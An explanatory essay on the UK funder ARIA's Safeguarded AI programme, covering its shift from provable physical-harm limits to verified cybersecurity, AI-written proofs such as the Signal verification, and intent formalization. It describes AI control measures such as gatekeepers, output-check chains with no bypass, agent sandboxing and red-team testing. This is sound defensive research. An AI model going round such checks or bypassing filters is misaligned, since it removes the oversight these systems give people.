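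Dalrymple didn't want to settle for the property that researchers prove most often. Specifications about a network's inputs and outputs, the thesis argued, can define adversarial robustness, "but not any physical kind of safety". Dalrymple's example of a better specification limits the chance that an AI hurts someone who would otherwise have been fine:

$$P(\text{injured when the AI acts, but not if it had done nothing}) \le p.$$

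To prove this, a verifier needs a model of what the AI's actions cause and of what would have happened without them.

Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate the idea in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Success might then persuade the main developers and governments to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In the thesis's simplified model, they would have reason to agree if this approach took less than 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

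Tractability already affected the choice of domain, since three of Dalrymple's seven criteria concerned it. A good domain would offer problems of increasing size, starting with trivial ones. Scientists would already understand it in principle, and its behaviour wouldn't depend too heavily on its exact starting state. The other four criteria included economic value and the need for trust.

### What changed, and the reasons ARIA gave

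ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop the machine learning that gatekeepers would need, but it cancelled the plan in November 2025. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. Dalrymple had also come to expect that none of the applicants would be worth funding. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", Dalrymple quickly agreed.

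ARIA moved the money to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple wanted these tools to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well as physical control systems. The leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Their connections once ran over dedicated wires but now cross the internet. Dalrymple said the programme had to have an impact sooner because of faster AI progress, and that feedback comes faster in information technology.

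Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second round of physical applications. These were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, according to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Such a demonstration made most sense if developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available, a hypothesis that ARIA says AI progress has falsified. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

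Most of these reasons have little to do with provability. ARIA's reason for cancelling the machine-learning work would have applied whatever property it wanted to prove, and the doubt about international agreement is a political judgement. Quick feedback does favour tractable work, but teams can get quick feedback from tests as well as from proofs. ARIA also didn't report any failed attempt to verify a power grid. It let the first-round projects finish, including one whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of their work.

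This is ARIA's own account, though, and a funder has little incentive to publicise doubts about its original plan. Familiarity may also have influenced the choice, since ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had led HACMS, the programme behind the verified drones.

### Security properties that people can state

The £20 million call for proposals that followed, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), is more explicit about the importance of provability. ARIA asks for software whose security can be specified and backed with machine-checkable evidence. It also favours targets that form a "tractability ladder", with easier proofs leading to harder ones. ARIA argues that attacks carried out only by "sending bits through wires" are a good subject because people can, in principle, describe everything such an attacker could do.

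That excludes phishing, badly configured systems and tampering with suppliers. ARIA cites estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave well over half of today's losses, and attackers might switch methods. ARIA responds that defenders could then concentrate on the remaining routes, as in the ten-unit illustration when finishing the provable task left more effort for the other one.

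Two of the call's six example targets concern AI systems directly. In one, a team would prove that everything an AI produces, including its commands to other software, passes through a chain of checks before it has any effect. The proof wouldn't cover whether the checks work. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the unsafe outputs that reach it, but a fifth of all unsafe outputs bypass it. The system then catches 72%. A system proven to have no bypass would catch 90%, but any further improvement would require a better filter, which people would have to test. The other target is software that limits an AI agent to the tools and files it has permission to use. ARIA says the goal is not to make the agent benign.

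Both properties are much narrower than a limit on injuries, but ARIA states their limits clearly, which makes it harder to read too much into them. Although the programme is about proof, it also funds a good deal of testing. ARIA set aside £2 million to £3 million for an independent team of attackers, because a specification may be incomplete and leave out real ways of attacking a system. In each eight-week cycle, the builders work on a component for six weeks, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the results.

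### Narrower targets and broader tools

The programme has kept much of its ambition in its theoretical work. Ammann still wants a language that can express a limit on harm compared with doing nothing and describe physical systems whose behaviour is partly random or unknown. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows several such projects still active in September 2026, including one on certifying AI agents "in the world". The revised thesis still lists electricity grids and clinical trials as possible applications.

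The commitments to applications are narrower. ARIA intends to move from cybersecurity to physical systems as the tools improve, but the revised thesis leaves open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year. For scientific models, Ammann suggests verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. This would be a loss, because a consistent climate model can still predict the wrong temperature.

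ARIA narrowed its first targets even as it broadened its tools, and the narrowing may or may not be temporary. The first projects were due to start in September 2026. In a later version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA said it would name the successful teams "in the coming months" and was accepting further proposals in quarterly batches. The call has not produced any results yet.

One programme can't show how much provability influenced the change, because AI capabilities, the political outlook and ARIA's leadership all changed within about a year. If funders of AI testing also moved towards cybersecurity, urgency would be a better explanation than provability. But the programme is a clear example of people planning to prove something about physical harm and then first funding proofs about software.

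### Asking the public what to prove

Dalrymple warned in his thesis that a reliable way to make AI meet any specification would be risky if the people affected had no say in the specification. ARIA therefore funded work on how to choose specifications. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six teams, whose backgrounds include law, economics and philosophy. One, at the University of Warwick, studies how to combine different people's safety preferences, and another works on public deliberation about specifications.

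This is difficult even in a simple case. Suppose three groups must agree on the highest acceptable yearly chance of a blackout, and they propose 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Taking the middle proposal gives a limit of 1 in 1,000, while averaging the three gives about 1 in 270. A verifier could prove that a controller meets either limit, but the proof wouldn't help the groups choose between them. Ammann wants specifications "defensibly close" to what the affected people would endorse on reflection.

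This is good evidence against the idea that people who work on proof lose interest in what they can't prove. But the work matters less after the change of targets. Most people would agree without a public debate that a web server shouldn't reveal its secret keys, and ARIA plans to draw on infrastructure operators and other users to get the specifications right for the cybersecurity projects. Public deliberation would matter much more for a power grid or a clinical trial.

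### When proof becomes cheap

Proofs about software used to take years of work. According to ARIA's call, the verified compiler CompCert took six person-years. Lean describes a more recent project in which Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify part of a programming language for financial contracts. The proof was 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies.

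AI has since gone much further. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, for example that stealing today's keys doesn't expose earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked on their own.

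The Signal proof covers unmodified machine code. The software's developers had not given up features or rewritten anything to suit a verifier, so the proof can't have made the software worse. If proofs of unmodified code become normal, ordinary software will have less need to be designed for verification, and the side effects of such design should become rarer. Neural networks may be different, since AI-written proofs don't remove the limits on what intervals and other relaxations can certify.

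If AI can prove most true statements about a program, people have less reason to prefer properties with easy proofs, but they still need a precise statement to prove. A precise statement can exist long before a proof does. Fermat's Last Theorem dates from the 17th century, but nobody proved it until the 1990s. Many of ARIA's example targets are similarly easy to specify, because engineers have already published detailed standards for secure connections. People could therefore still favour convenient properties, choosing those that are easy to specify instead of those that are easy to prove.

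Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions". For Signal, these come to about 26,000 lines, including a description of how the processor behaves. Lean checks the 6.5 million lines of proof, so nobody has to read them. A reviewer reading 100 lines an hour would need about 260 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read the specs and assumptions.

### Turning intentions into specifications

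Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the main problem with AI-written code is now finding out whether it does what the user wanted. Intent formalization means automatically translating an informal request into specifications that a computer can check, ranging from single examples of correct output to full logical descriptions that a verifier can use.

Suppose a user asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or to remove every repeated number entirely (1, 3, 4). Lahiri specifies the second meaning with two conditions. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the original list, and every number that occurs exactly once in the original list must be in the result.

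Lahiri's test of a specification has two parts. It should accept the right output, and it should reject outputs that someone has deliberately altered. The score for the second part is

$$\frac{\text{altered outputs rejected}}{\text{altered outputs tried}}.$$

If the correct output is [1, 3, 4], the altered outputs might be [1, 2, 3, 4], [1, 3], [] and [1, 3, 3, 4]. Lahiri's specification rejects the first three, so it scores 75%. It accepts [1, 3, 3, 4] because 3 occurs only once in the original list and neither condition limits how often it appears in the result. A verifier could therefore correctly certify that a program meets the specification even if the program adds duplicates instead of removing them.

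Experts make similar mistakes. Reviewers rated an AI-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share as "strong". The specification required only that every element of the result appear in both lists, with no repeats, so a program that always returned an empty list would have passed. Automatic tests found this flaw and other errors that the reviewers had missed.

The measurements so far are encouraging but limited. In a 2024 test on hundreds of real bugs in Java programs, AI-written specifications caught one in eight. GPT-4 wrote much better specifications than GPT-3.5, so today's models would probably catch more. Another study had 15 professional developers use TiCoder, a tool that generates several versions of a program and asks the user about cases where the versions give different outputs. The share of AI-written code that the developers judged correctly rose from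 40% to 84%. Lahiri helped develop TiCoder, and the study used small benchmark problems.

These methods need someone who can recognise the right answer. A user can easily tell whether a short list is correct, but Lahiri doubts that anyone knows what a specification should look like for a machine-learning pipeline, or for software that responds to events at unpredictable times. For an AI that gives advice, people would have to judge each answer's effects, and they might disagree. Lahiri's score could then show that a specification matches one group's examples, but it would not solve the Warwick team's problem of combining preferences.
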